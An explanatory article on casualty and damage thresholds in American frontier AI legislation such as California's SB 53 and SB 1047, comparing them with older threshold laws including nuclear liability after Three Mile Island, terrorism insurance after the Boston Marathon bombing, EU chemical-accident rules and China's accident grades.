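# Casualty and damage thresholds in frontier AI law

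## Risk categories, legal triggers and harm thresholds

A casualty or damage threshold is a number in a law that sets how much harm must occur, or be at risk of occurring, before the law applies. Since 2024, American legislators have put such numbers into bills and statutes on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Government-commissioned scientific reports on frontier AI describe kinds of risk without specifying their size.

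The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, where people deliberately use a system to cause harm; malfunctions, where a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways; and systemic risks, which arise from wide deployment across society and the economy. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI developers that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of more than $1 billion in property damage.

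The three classes form a risk taxonomy, which is descriptive and places no legal duties on developers. California's law, by contrast, requires a large developer to assess any risk that fits its definition and to publish how it does so. The taxonomy doesn't provide the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage, so legislators had to choose them.

### What the three classes contain

The countries at the British government's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 agreed to support a shared scientific assessment, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. An interim version came out in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), drew on 96 experts, including nominees of 30 countries, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations. The second edition, published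 in February 2026, kept the three risk classes but not all of their contents.

| Class | January 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability issues; bias; loss of control | Reliability challenges; loss of control |
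| Systemic risks | Labour market; global divide in AI research; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

Each class mixes harms of very different size. Malicious use runs from a cloned voice that tricks someone into sending money to help with making a biological weapon. Malfunctions include a chatbot's false medical advice, and also loss of control, the report's name for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way back. Among the systemic risks are job losses and a decline in critical thinking among people who lean on AI tools. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for large-scale harm from the most capable models.)

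Between the editions, the list shrank from thirteen topics to eight. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations scientific panel. They name bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the dropped subjects. The divide in AI research also lost its own section. Single points of failure moved from the risk chapter to the risk management chapter, where they treat reliance on a few models as an institutional problem because a fault in one model can spread to every hospital, bank or school whose software runs on it. They added human autonomy as a new topic. They also expanded manipulation from public opinion to any belief or behaviour. It now includes unintended effects, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which don't fit well under the heading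 of malicious use.

The report acknowledges that its risk categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and that a risk may fall into several. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) surveyed overviews of catastrophic and existential AI risk and found their coverage and categories fairly subjective. One separates decisive from accumulative risks, and another separates accidents or misuse from misaligned goals. Subjective boundaries do little harm in a scientific report, whose readers can regroup the material, but they matter more to a company facing a fine.

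### Why the report sets no minimum harm

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and the later editions keep that meaning. The definition sets no minimum severity, so it covers both a small harm that happens every day and an enormous one that may never happen.

The writers also wanted to be comprehensive. In the interim version they included some malicious uses while warning that, on the evidence of the time, these might not be serious risks at all. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues gave a stronger warning that a risk's presence in the report does not imply that it is likely, severe or in need of policy action. Their mandate was another reason not to set a minimum level of harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, and Bengio leaves it to policymakers to choose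 how much caution an ambiguous risk deserves, a choice that a minimum would have partly made for them.

Even with a freer mandate, the writers would have had trouble finding a defensible figure. AI-generated sexual images are one of the better documented harms. The 2026 edition cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had made such images of them without their consent. Most other evidence on fake content comes from incident databases and journalism, and victims often keep quiet. The evidence on loss of control came from laboratory studies and theory, and the writers judged that the systems of early 2026 lacked the capabilities to pose the risk. It is hard to place these two harms on one scale of severity, and harder still to set a threshold on it. In 2025, Bengio listed sensible risk thresholds among the questions on which researchers broadly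 agreed that progress would help.

AI capabilities can improve quickly and in leaps, while evidence about their effects arrives slowly, which creates what both editions call an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose, and even entrench, measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for proof, society may be unprepared or it may be too late for prevention. Bengio gives the modest example of cheating with AI in schools and universities, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. He also describes two partial solutions. Some schemes require developers to add protections when new evidence of danger appears, and others require them to produce evidence of safety before they release a model.

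A harm threshold specifies which disasters companies and officials should look for, but they still have to find out how likely those disasters are, so the dilemma remains.

### Harm thresholds and scope thresholds

A legal trigger is a condition in a law that, once met, creates a duty, a power or a liability. A harm threshold, which can be part of a trigger, is the number of casualties or the amount of damage that a harm must reach before a legal definition covers it. A scope threshold determines which models and companies the law covers, usually by computing power or revenue. SB 53 defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers of such models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

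The statute's computing threshold and its harm threshold are separate tests, and a case can meet one without the other. If a model trained with less computing power than the threshold helps someone kill 200 people, the statute does not cover its developer, regardless of the death toll. If a model above the threshold contributes to 30 deaths, the statute covers its developer, but the harm does not meet the statutory definition of catastrophic, so only provisions with a lower harm threshold can apply.

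Compute thresholds and casualty thresholds have opposite weaknesses. Bengio calls computing power an unreliable proxy for risk, though it is easy to measure and developers know it long before any harm occurs. The proxy has since become weaker because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it, which a count of training operations misses. A casualty count measures something people plainly care about, but nobody can know it in advance.

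### Five jobs for one number

Legislators can attach a harm threshold to quite different consequences, and a figure that suits one may suit another badly.

The mildest use of a casualty or damage threshold is to set what companies must assess. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The threshold determines which scenarios the framework must cover, and the duty applies even if nobody has died. Companies wrote such frameworks voluntarily before any statute required them. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. They found that most frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI behaviour, and that explicit quantitative risk limits of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power are rare. The statutory threshold therefore adds a common minimum for severity,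 but it also gives companies a reason to leave out smaller harms.

A threshold can also determine what a company must report to the state. A high threshold excludes near misses, which by definition kill few people or none, even though regulators learn a good deal from them. A death toll may also take weeks to become clear, and by then a report is too late to serve as an early warning. These are reasons for a reporting law to set a lower threshold, or to list some events that companies must report whatever the toll.

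A harm threshold may determine whether an employee who warns the authorities is legally protected from dismissal. The employee has to judge in advance whether a danger is large enough to qualify, often with only part of the company's information. A law can reduce the risk that an employee loses protection by misjudging the harm if it covers anyone with reasonable grounds to believe the danger qualifies.

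The threshold matters most when it determines whether the state can block a model's release. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", a term defined using casualty and damage figures. A mistaken ban harms a developer far more than an unnecessary page in a safety document does, so a high threshold is easier to justify for bans than for reporting requirements.

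Whether a lower liability threshold favours developers depends on how the law uses it. Lowering the threshold exposes developers to more claims if the law penalises harms above it, but protects them from more claims if the law shields them from liability for those harms.

### Before the harm and after it

These jobs also differ in timing. Some apply to a risk before anything has happened, and others to an outcome. Chin's division of each catastrophic risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence helps show the difference. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a dangerous agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Capability tests assess the hazard, incident reports can follow the event, and deaths can be counted only once the consequence has occurred. A law that uses a death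 count any earlier must therefore rely on a prediction.

An outcome threshold is met when an incident kills or seriously injures more than a set number of people. A risk threshold is met when the probability of such an incident exceeds the highest level that the law tolerates, so it needs both a casualty figure and a probability. SB 53 sets the casualty figure at more than 50 people but gives no numerical probability, requiring instead that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

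Setting a harm threshold in advance is partly consistent with standard risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a standard sequence in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it identifies or analyses any particular danger. Bengio describes how some nuclear regulators also limit probability, requiring reactor operators to calculate the chance of specified events and keep it below a set value. This lets a publicly accountable body decide what risk is acceptable in terms that outsiders can check. He adds that AI developers do not typically work this way, because nobody can yet quantify the chances well enough. An AI statute that set a probability limit today would therefore require a calculation that no one knows how to do.

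A threshold on severity also ignores expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. For example, one hypothetical release might carry a 1% chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people, an expected toll of 10, while another is almost certain to contribute to an accident that kills 40. A threshold of more than 50 deaths covers the first release and misses the second, even though the second's expected toll is about four times as high. Legislators may still want that result if they think ordinary courts can deal with 40 deaths but would struggle with 1,000.

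The economist Steven Shavell gave that view a firmer basis in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), which compares rules that apply before an accident with lawsuits that follow it. He argues that lawsuits work well when private parties know more about the danger than the state does, but poorly when the injurer could never pay for the full harm or could escape being sued. Administrative costs also tend to favour lawsuits, since most risky conduct ends without an accident. Frontier AI has features that favour each approach. Bengio and colleagues stress that developers know far more about their models than governments do, but they also describe harms that are hard to trace to a design choice, with responsibility spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users. A large enough disaster could also exceed the assets of any company. The case for acting before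 the harm is therefore strongest for the largest harms, which a high threshold crudely picks out.

### Rules and standards

Legal theorists have long debated whether a law should specify a number. Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, set out the usual economic version of the question in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). With a rule, such as a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour, lawmakers settle the content of the law in advance. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, they leave much of the content to whoever applies it later. Rules take more work to write, since somebody has to study the matter and pick the figure, but standards take more work to apply, since drivers, police and judges must each work out what "excessive" means.

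From December 1995, Montana had no numeric daytime speed limit, only a standard requiring motorists to drive at a speed "reasonable and proper" for the conditions. An officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 mph, and in *State v. Stanko* (1998) the state's supreme court struck the provision down as too vague. The state's own lawyer had been unable to tell the court what speed would have been lawful. Montana restored numeric limits the next year, with 75 mph on its interstates.

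The case shows that a numerical limit gives drivers notice and restricts the officer's discretion, but fits the danger badly. A limit of 75 permits reckless driving on ice and forbids some safe driving on a dry, empty road. It also makes driving at 76 unlawful, although that is almost equally dangerous as driving at 75. Duncan Kennedy, in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976), observed that a clear line also lets a person of bad will go right up to it. Kaplow thought that writers overstated the problem of fit because they tended to compare simple rules with complicated standards. Lawmakers can write a complicated rule, with a lower limit for ice, if they are willing to do the extra work.

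In Kaplow's account, the choice between a rule and a standard depends heavily on how often people will use the law. Writing a rule is worth the effort when many people will rely on it, but wasteful for a situation that may never arise. Incidents with more than 50 casualties should be rare, which favours a standard that a court applies afterwards. But a developer has to consult the definition each time it assesses a new model, and its staff may consult it before they speak to the authorities. Those uses seem to favour a rule.

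Without a number in the statute, the meaning of "catastrophic" would be open to dispute. Chin illustrates catastrophic risk with several million fatalities, tens of thousands of times the Californian figure. A developer could cite that usage in good faith to argue that an attack with 500 victims fell short, and an official could call ten deaths a catastrophe because the public was angry. The statutory figure rules out both arguments.

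SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties still depends on standards that require judgment. Someone must decide which injuries are "serious", whether a risk was foreseeable, and whether the model contributed enough to the harm to count. A company that can't dispute the number of casualties will dispute how those standards apply.

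## Casualty and damage thresholds in older laws, 1957–2025

Legislators used casualty counts and damage figures long before anyone applied them to AI. Such numbers appear in American laws on nuclear liability and terrorism insurance, European rules on chemical plants and Chinese rules on workplace accidents. Many people thought that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant obviously met the test in the nuclear liability law, and that the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing obviously met the test in the terrorism insurance law.

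### Nuclear liability and Three Mile Island

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much the owners of a nuclear power plant can owe the public after an accident. Supporters argued that nobody would build commercial reactors without a limit. Critics see the limit as an unjustified subsidy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

The limit protects reactor owners by capping what they pay for damage from an accident. Above it, Congress decides whether to find more money. The limit was $560 million in 1979 and is now about $16.3 billion per incident. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance, and if the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a 5% surcharge. Damage from a severe accident might still exceed the limit. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 caused more than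 $90 billion of damage to the Japanese public, while the limit for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion.

An insurance fund is little help to neighbours who can't prove that the operator was negligent, so in *Public Law 89-645* (1966) Congress created a category called the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The operator's insurance policies and its indemnity agreement with the government contain waivers that take effect once the regulator finds that such an occurrence has happened. The operator then can't argue that it was not at fault or that the claimant's own conduct contributed to the injury. It also can't rely on a state's time limit if the claimant sues within three years of discovering the harm and ten years of the accident. Claimants must still prove their injury, what caused it and how much it cost them. The waivers come close to imposing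 strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, which later proposals would extend to AI developers.

The 1966 statute contains no casualty or damage figure. It requires the regulator to find that the release of radiation beyond the site was "substantial" and that the damage there was or would probably be "substantial", and to write criteria for both findings. The Atomic Energy Commission, the regulator at the time, wrote the criteria in 1968, and they are still in force in the part of the Code of Federal Regulations headed *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*.

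The first criterion concerns radiation. Someone offsite must have received, or have been in a position to receive, more than a set dose, such as 20 rem to the whole body or 30 rem to the thyroid (a rem is a unit of radiation dose). Contamination of at least 100 square metres of offsite property above set levels also suffices. The second criterion concerns damage, and any one of these findings satisfies it:

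- five or more people offsite die or go to hospital within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury from the radioactive or other hazardous properties of the nuclear material;
- one person suffers $2.5 million of damage, or everyone together suffers $5 million;
- at least 50 people suffer $5,000 of damage each, and the total reaches $1 million.

The accident at Three Mile Island met the damage criterion without meeting the radiation one, which the drafters had considered extremely unlikely because they set the radiation levels so low. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Pennsylvania plant partly melted down. The accident wrecked the reactor and drove families from their homes, but it released little radiation. By 2000, insurers had paid more than $70 million, mostly for evacuation costs. That is fourteen times the $5 million in the damage criterion. The highest dose anyone actually received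 was probably about 75 millirem, less than a 250th of the whole-body threshold.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the regulator's role, found in its *Determination* (1980) that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The accident had not met the radiation criterion, and the Commission made no finding on damage. It conceded that the accident was extraordinary "in ordinary parlance".

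The staff had to make several choices before they could do the arithmetic of comparing doses with the thresholds. They decided that the accident lasted from 28 March to 9 May, that "offsite" began at the permanent fence on the island, and that someone who "could have been" exposed need not be a real person. These choices were generous to claimants. In one calculation, the staff assumed a person who kept moving into the area of highest radiation throughout the accident, and the upper-bound doses were still only 4% to 25% of the thresholds.

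Lawyers for local residents proposed a different imaginary person, a child at the site boundary who stayed downwind through all 43 days of iodine releases. They said the child's thyroid dose would have met the criterion. The Commission rejected the scenario as unrealistic. It also declined to treat the thresholds as rigid, because radiation measurements always have a margin of error. Reasonable estimates in the "tens of rems" would count, but figures that could be reached only with extreme assumptions would not.

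Congress wanted a quick decision so that injured people could recover money soon after an accident, and partly for that reason it barred courts from reviewing the decision. Under the regulation, if the regulator lacks enough information within seven days of learning of an event, it publishes a notice asking for evidence. If it neither decides within 90 days of the notice nor extends the deadline, the event is treated as not extraordinary. The Three Mile Island notice appeared on 23 July 1979, almost four months after the accident. After a hearing and two rounds of public comment, the Commission decided on 16 April 1980, nearly thirteen months after the accident. The residents' lawyers thought even that was too early, because the damaged plant might release more radiation.

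The damage criterion would have been even harder to apply. Residents were suing over mental suffering, lost business and falling property values, and no one could put a dollar figure on these losses before long litigation. The Commission also doubted that Congress had meant to count losses that radiation did not cause. It promised to revise the criteria, and in 1985 it proposed three alternatives. Two of them would have cut the whole-body dose threshold from 20 rem to 5 and replaced estimates of dollar damage with things officials can count quickly, such as the number of people evacuated or out of work.

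Utilities objected, and the Commission dropped the plan in *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000). Its best argument was that a dose of 5 rem does not normally cause symptoms, so the lower figure could have deprived operators of their defences after a release that was unlikely to cause detectable injury. The Commission also now believed that experts could estimate monetary damage in time. The decision answered a petition that the consumer group Public Citizen had filed in July 1979, a delay the group highlighted in the title of its press release, *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000).

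The finding harmed the residents less than the Commission's critics feared, at least economically. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families without waiting for any ruling, and later settled a class action over economic harm, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes. The last litigation did not end until 2003. A finding in the residents' favour would have spared them from proving negligence, but anyone who blamed an illness on the accident would still have had to show that radiation caused it.

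### Terrorism insurance and the Boston Marathon

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and commits the federal government to sharing the largest losses. The Act uses two damage figures, one to decide whether an event counts as terrorism for insurance purposes and a much larger one to decide whether the government pays.

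The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act covers an event only if the Treasury Secretary certifies it as an act of terrorism. The Secretary may not do so if property and casualty insurance losses are $5 million or less, according to the U.S. Treasury's *TRIA Consolidated Statute*, and no court may review the decision. The federal government pays only if total industry losses from certified acts exceed a programme trigger. The trigger was $100 million in 2013 and 2015, then rose in yearly steps to $200 million from 2020, according to FindLaw's *An Overview of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*. Each insurer must also absorb a deductible, which since 2015 has been 20% of its premiums from the previous year.

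On 15 April 2013 two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. Few Americans doubted that it was terrorism, but the property and casualty losses came to only about $2.5 million, according to state figures in Risk & Insurance's *Boston Bombing*. That was half the Act's minimum. The Act leaves out life and health insurance, so the deaths and hospital bills added little to the total. A measure of dead and injured would have ranked the bombing among the worst attacks on American soil since 2001.

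Seventeen months after the Boston bombing, Treasury had still not determined whether it was an act of terrorism. Insurance Journal's *Treasury Hasn’t Determined Boston Bombing Was ‘Act of Terrorism’ Under TRIA* (2014) pointed out that the statute set no deadline for the decision. A spokesperson said that month only that the Secretary "has not determined" that there had been an act of terrorism. Claims Journal (2023) later reported that Treasury had reviewed the bombing internally and declined to certify it because the losses were below $5 million, a reason it could have announced early on.

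The silence mattered because certification affects which private policies pay. Ordinary commercial policies generally exclude certified acts of terrorism, so certifying the bombing could have left businesses without terrorism cover to bear their own losses. Businesses that had bought terrorism cover risked having their claims refused if the bombing was not certified. WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, reported that an insurer refused one such business's $9,000 claim because Treasury had not certified the attack. The business then cancelled the cover. The federal government would have paid nothing even if Treasury had certified the attack, because the losses were far below $100 million.

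Risk managers asked for a deadline of 60 to 90 days, complaining that the wait had left many policyholders "in limbo" (Insurance Journal, 2015). When Congress renewed the Act in 2015, it ordered Treasury to study the certification process. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the resulting rules include some public notices but still do not require Treasury to announce that it is considering whether to review an event. Most insurers GAO interviewed said that if Treasury stayed silent again, they could be unsure whether to pay claims and risk breaking state law or their own contracts.

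### Chemical accidents in the European Union

The European Union's Seveso III Directive of 2012, named after the Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976, covers sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. Its casualty and damage figures only determine which accidents national governments must report to the European Commission.

The thresholds are very low. An event qualifies if it kills one person, puts six people inside the site or one person outside it in hospital for at least 24 hours, or causes €2 million of damage to property on the site or €500,000 beyond it. Some criteria combine the number of people with the length of the disruption. An evacuation qualifies if it lasts more than two hours and the number of people multiplied by the hours reaches 500, so moving 200 people out for three hours would count.

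Even if nobody is hurt, a government must report a fire, explosion or leak that involves at least 5% of the quantity of a substance that places a site in the Directive's stricter tier. For chlorine, that 5% is 1.25 tonnes. The Directive also calls for governments to report accidents and near misses below all of these thresholds when they hold a technical lesson for prevention.

The operator's duty to alert the national authority has no casualty threshold. It applies to any "major accident", which the Directive defines by "serious danger" to health or the environment, and the operator must act as soon as practicable. The national authority then decides whether the accident meets the criteria for a report to the Commission, which the government has up to a year to submit. The Commission uses these reports to build a shared database from which other countries can learn, so they need not arrive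 quickly enough for an emergency response. No company becomes liable because its accident enters the database, so a government has little reason to dispute borderline cases, such as whether a worker spent 23 hours in hospital or 24.

### China's four grades of accident

A 2007 State Council regulation sorts every workplace accident in China into one of four grades using numerical thresholds. The grade determines how high in the government the accident must be reported, who investigates it and how large the fine is. An accident falls into the higher grade if it reaches the figure in any one column.

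| Grade | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct economic loss | Level of government that investigates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Fewer than 3 | Fewer than 10 | Under 10 million yuan | County |
| Larger | 3 to 9 | 10 to 49 | 10 million to under 50 million yuan | City |
| Major | 10 to 29 | 50 to 99 | 50 million to under 100 million yuan | Province |
| Particularly serious | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million yuan or more | State Council, or a department it authorises |

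The head of the company must report an accident to the county authorities within one hour of learning of it. Each level of government then has two hours to pass the report to the next. Reports of ordinary accidents go up to the city, while reports of major or particularly serious ones go to the central government. Reports don't have to include the final toll. If more people die within 30 days of the accident, or within seven days for a fire or road accident, the company must update the report, and a higher level of government may take over the investigation.

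Investigators normally have 60 days to submit their findings, with a possible extension of another 60. Under the Work Safety Law as amended in 2021, a company faces a fine of 300,000 to 1 million yuan if it is responsible for an ordinary accident, and 10 million to 20 million yuan if the accident is particularly serious. The company's head can be fined 40% to 100% of a year's income, depending on the accident's grade.

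This arrangement avoids the all-or-nothing result of the American tests, but it creates three boundaries where the American laws have one. A tenth death moves the inquiry from the city to the province and raises the minimum fine from 1 million to 2 million yuan. Companies and local officials therefore have a motive to undercount, which helps explain why the 2007 regulation sets separate, heavy fines for false reports and concealment.

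Chinese standard-setters have also begun to grade AI incidents. Their September 2025 guidelines define four levels of severity for security incidents in generative AI services (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The guidelines use the stages of China's general emergency system, from prevention to recovery.

### Matching the number to the job

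| Threshold | What it governs | Who decides | Time to a decision | Inflation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price-Anderson limit | Liability | Regulator sets it; Congress decides on anything above | Fixed before an accident | Adjusted every five years |
| Extraordinary nuclear occurrence | Liability defences | Nuclear regulator | 90 days from notice by default; thirteen months after Three Mile Island | Dollar figures unchanged since 1968 |
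| Terrorism certification | Which insurance pays | Treasury Secretary | No statutory deadline at the time of Boston | Unchanged since 2002 |
| Terrorism programme trigger | Federal money | Follows from insurers' total losses | As losses accumulate | Fixed steps to $200 million in 2020 |
| Seveso III criteria | Reporting | National authorities | Up to one year | Unchanged since the previous directive of 1996 |
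| Chinese grades | Reporting level, investigation and fines | Government at each level | Hours, with 30 days for revision | Unchanged since 2007 |

The European and Chinese laws support the case for low reporting thresholds, or none, since neither requires a death toll before the first alert. That support comes from the laws' design, because nobody has tried the same system with a higher threshold to see what regulators would miss.

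High thresholds for exceptional remedies have weaker support. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a sound reason for excluding minor releases from the special liability rules, since ordinary lawsuits can handle them. But the rules were supposed to bring quick payment after a serious accident, and Three Mile Island, the worst commercial reactor accident in American history, did not qualify. An accident had to meet both a radiation criterion and a damage criterion, and Three Mile Island fell short on radiation dose. The $5 million damage figure was modest even in 1979. The Seveso and Chinese criteria are much easier to meet because an accident needs to satisfy only one of them. SB 53's casualty and property figures are also alternatives.

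The kind of harm a threshold counts can matter more than the size of the number. A $5 million threshold is far below the $200 million trigger for federal terrorism money, yet it excluded an attack with hundreds of casualties because it didn't count the kind of loss that attack mainly caused. Similarly, an accident with 30 deaths and no injuries reaches China's highest grade but falls short of California's casualty figure.

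Legislators have updated the sums that companies and governments pay more readily than the sums that trigger a legal test. Congress indexed the nuclear liability limit and raised the terrorism programme trigger, but it left the $5 million certification figure unchanged, and the nuclear regulator kept its $5 million damage criterion. China raised its fines but did not change its grades. American consumer prices have risen roughly ninefold since 1968, so the nuclear damage criterion now covers accidents about a ninth as costly, in real terms, as its drafters intended. This is fairly harmless for a reporting duty, since it only brings in more reports, but a remedy meant for exceptional cases would gradually come to apply to ordinary ones.

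The numerical thresholds limited official discretion in both American disputes. No reasonable estimate brought the Three Mile Island doses near the thresholds, and Treasury could not have certified the Boston bombing however serious it considered the attack. But officials still decided what to count, which scenarios were realistic and when to rule, and the statutes barred courts from reviewing their decisions. An event was treated as below the threshold until officials ruled otherwise, so delay had the same effect as a negative ruling. Under SB 53, the developer makes the first judgment, and it has a larger stake in the answer than Treasury or the nuclear regulator had.

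## California's SB 1047 and its veto, 2024

SB 1047 was the first prominent AI bill to set a numerical threshold for harm, which was $500 million of damage. For deaths and injuries, it used the term "mass casualties" without giving a number. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so no court or official ever had to apply it.

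The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, as well as some expensive adaptations of those models. A state agency would have updated the computing figures by regulation every year from 2027. Apart from an automatic adjustment for inflation, only the legislature could have changed the harm figure.

### What counted as critical harm

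The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defined "critical harm" as any of four kinds of harm "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model or a copy or adaptation of one.

One kind of critical harm was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties. The bill didn't say how many victims that meant or whether the injured counted as well as the dead. Emergency services often use "mass casualty" for any incident that overwhelms local ambulances and hospitals, which a coach crash can do in a rural county. A prosecutor could have argued for that meaning, while a developer could have argued that the term required many deaths. This category also had no monetary threshold for damage, so an attack that contaminated a port with radioactive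 material but hurt few people would not have qualified, whatever the clean-up cost.

Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure counted if they led to mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The model had to carry out the attack or provide "precise instructions" for it, so general advice about hacking would not have been enough. Critical infrastructure meant systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. The $500 million wasn't limited to property damage, unlike the $1 billion in SB 53. But the bill didn't specify whether it included lost business, which may be most of the cost when an attack shuts down a power grid.

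The same two thresholds applied when a model acting with limited human oversight did something that would be a crime if a human did it. The conduct had to result in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property. Only crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence counted, along with soliciting or aiding them. The comparison with a human is awkward because the bill didn't explain what state of mind to imagine for a model. Whether a clerk who moves money to the wrong account has committed theft, for example, depends on what the clerk intended.

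The list ended with a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

The bill also excluded three kinds of harm. The first was harm from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The second was harm from a model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to that software's ability to cause the harm. The third was harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. Because that list includes storage, a developer that let thieves take its model might still have been held responsible for harm they caused with it.

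From January 2026, the $500 million damage threshold would have risen each year with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100, although experts might struggle to estimate such losses even to the nearest $50 million. The adjustment would have kept inflation from reducing the threshold's real value, as it has for the federal criteria for nuclear accidents. At 3% inflation, the threshold would have reached about $672 million after ten years.

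### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

The bill that Wiener introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), used a different central term, "hazardous capability", which meant a model's capability to enable one of the listed harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without such a model. "Critical harm" was only a label for the list. The bill required developers to determine, before training a model, whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it would have a hazardous capability.

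The February list measured cyberattacks and autonomous crimes only in dollars. A cyberattack that killed 300 people by shutting down hospitals but caused $100 million in damage would have fallen below the threshold and could have qualified only through the catch-all. The Boston Marathon bombing exposed the same defect in the terrorism insurance law.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, supported the bill but asked Wiener to drop the $500 million figure. Its letter appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The institute called the figure "remarkably high" and argued that developers would find it extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing. It said a developer whose model could help attack critical infrastructure should deal with that risk whether or not the damage would verifiably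 pass $500 million. It also noted that the bill counted only casualties for weapons and only damage for everything else, and asked that property damage count for weapons too.

In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection fixed half of this mismatch. The marked-up text in its *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) adds "mass casualties" to the cyberattack and autonomous-conduct categories. It keeps the $500 million damage threshold and leaves the weapons category without a damage figure.

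The same committee dropped the term "hazardous capability". It said it was tidying the draft, which switched between two terms and defined one by reference to the other. But the change also shifted the bill's focus from what a model can do to how likely it is to cause harm. A model may be able to help with a weapon and still pose little risk if the developer's safeguards work, and the final text would have required developers to account for safeguards in their testing.

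The committee had a more substantial objection to the phrase "significantly more difficult". It gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, whose maker could argue that the bill did not apply because anyone who wanted to stab people could have used a knife. Wiener and the bill's sponsors said they had meant only to exempt information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the committee replaced the phrase with an exclusion for publicly accessible information. It admitted that this was imperfect because, for instance, the public information might itself have come from another advanced AI.

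Wiener made further changes in August. Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. The amendments narrowed the public-information exclusion to information an ordinary person could reasonably access. Harm would still count if a model helped someone release a bioweapon by piecing together obscure virology papers, as an expert might. The amendments also changed "enabled" to "materially enabled". Many of the August changes followed suggestions from the AI developer Anthropic, which then gave the bill cautious support, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*.

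| | February 2024 | June 2024 committee draft | Final text, August 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Mass casualties | Mass casualties | Mass casualties |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | $500 million | Mass casualties or $500 million | Mass casualties or $500 million, with the model attacking or giving precise instructions |
| Crime-like conduct by the model | $500 million; any violation of the Penal Code | Mass casualties or $500 million; serious or violent felonies | Mass casualties or $500 million; crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
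| Catch-all | Other threats of comparable severity | Other grave harms of comparable severity | Other grave harms of comparable severity |
| The model's part in the harm | Makes it significantly easier | Causes or enables it | Causes or materially enables it |
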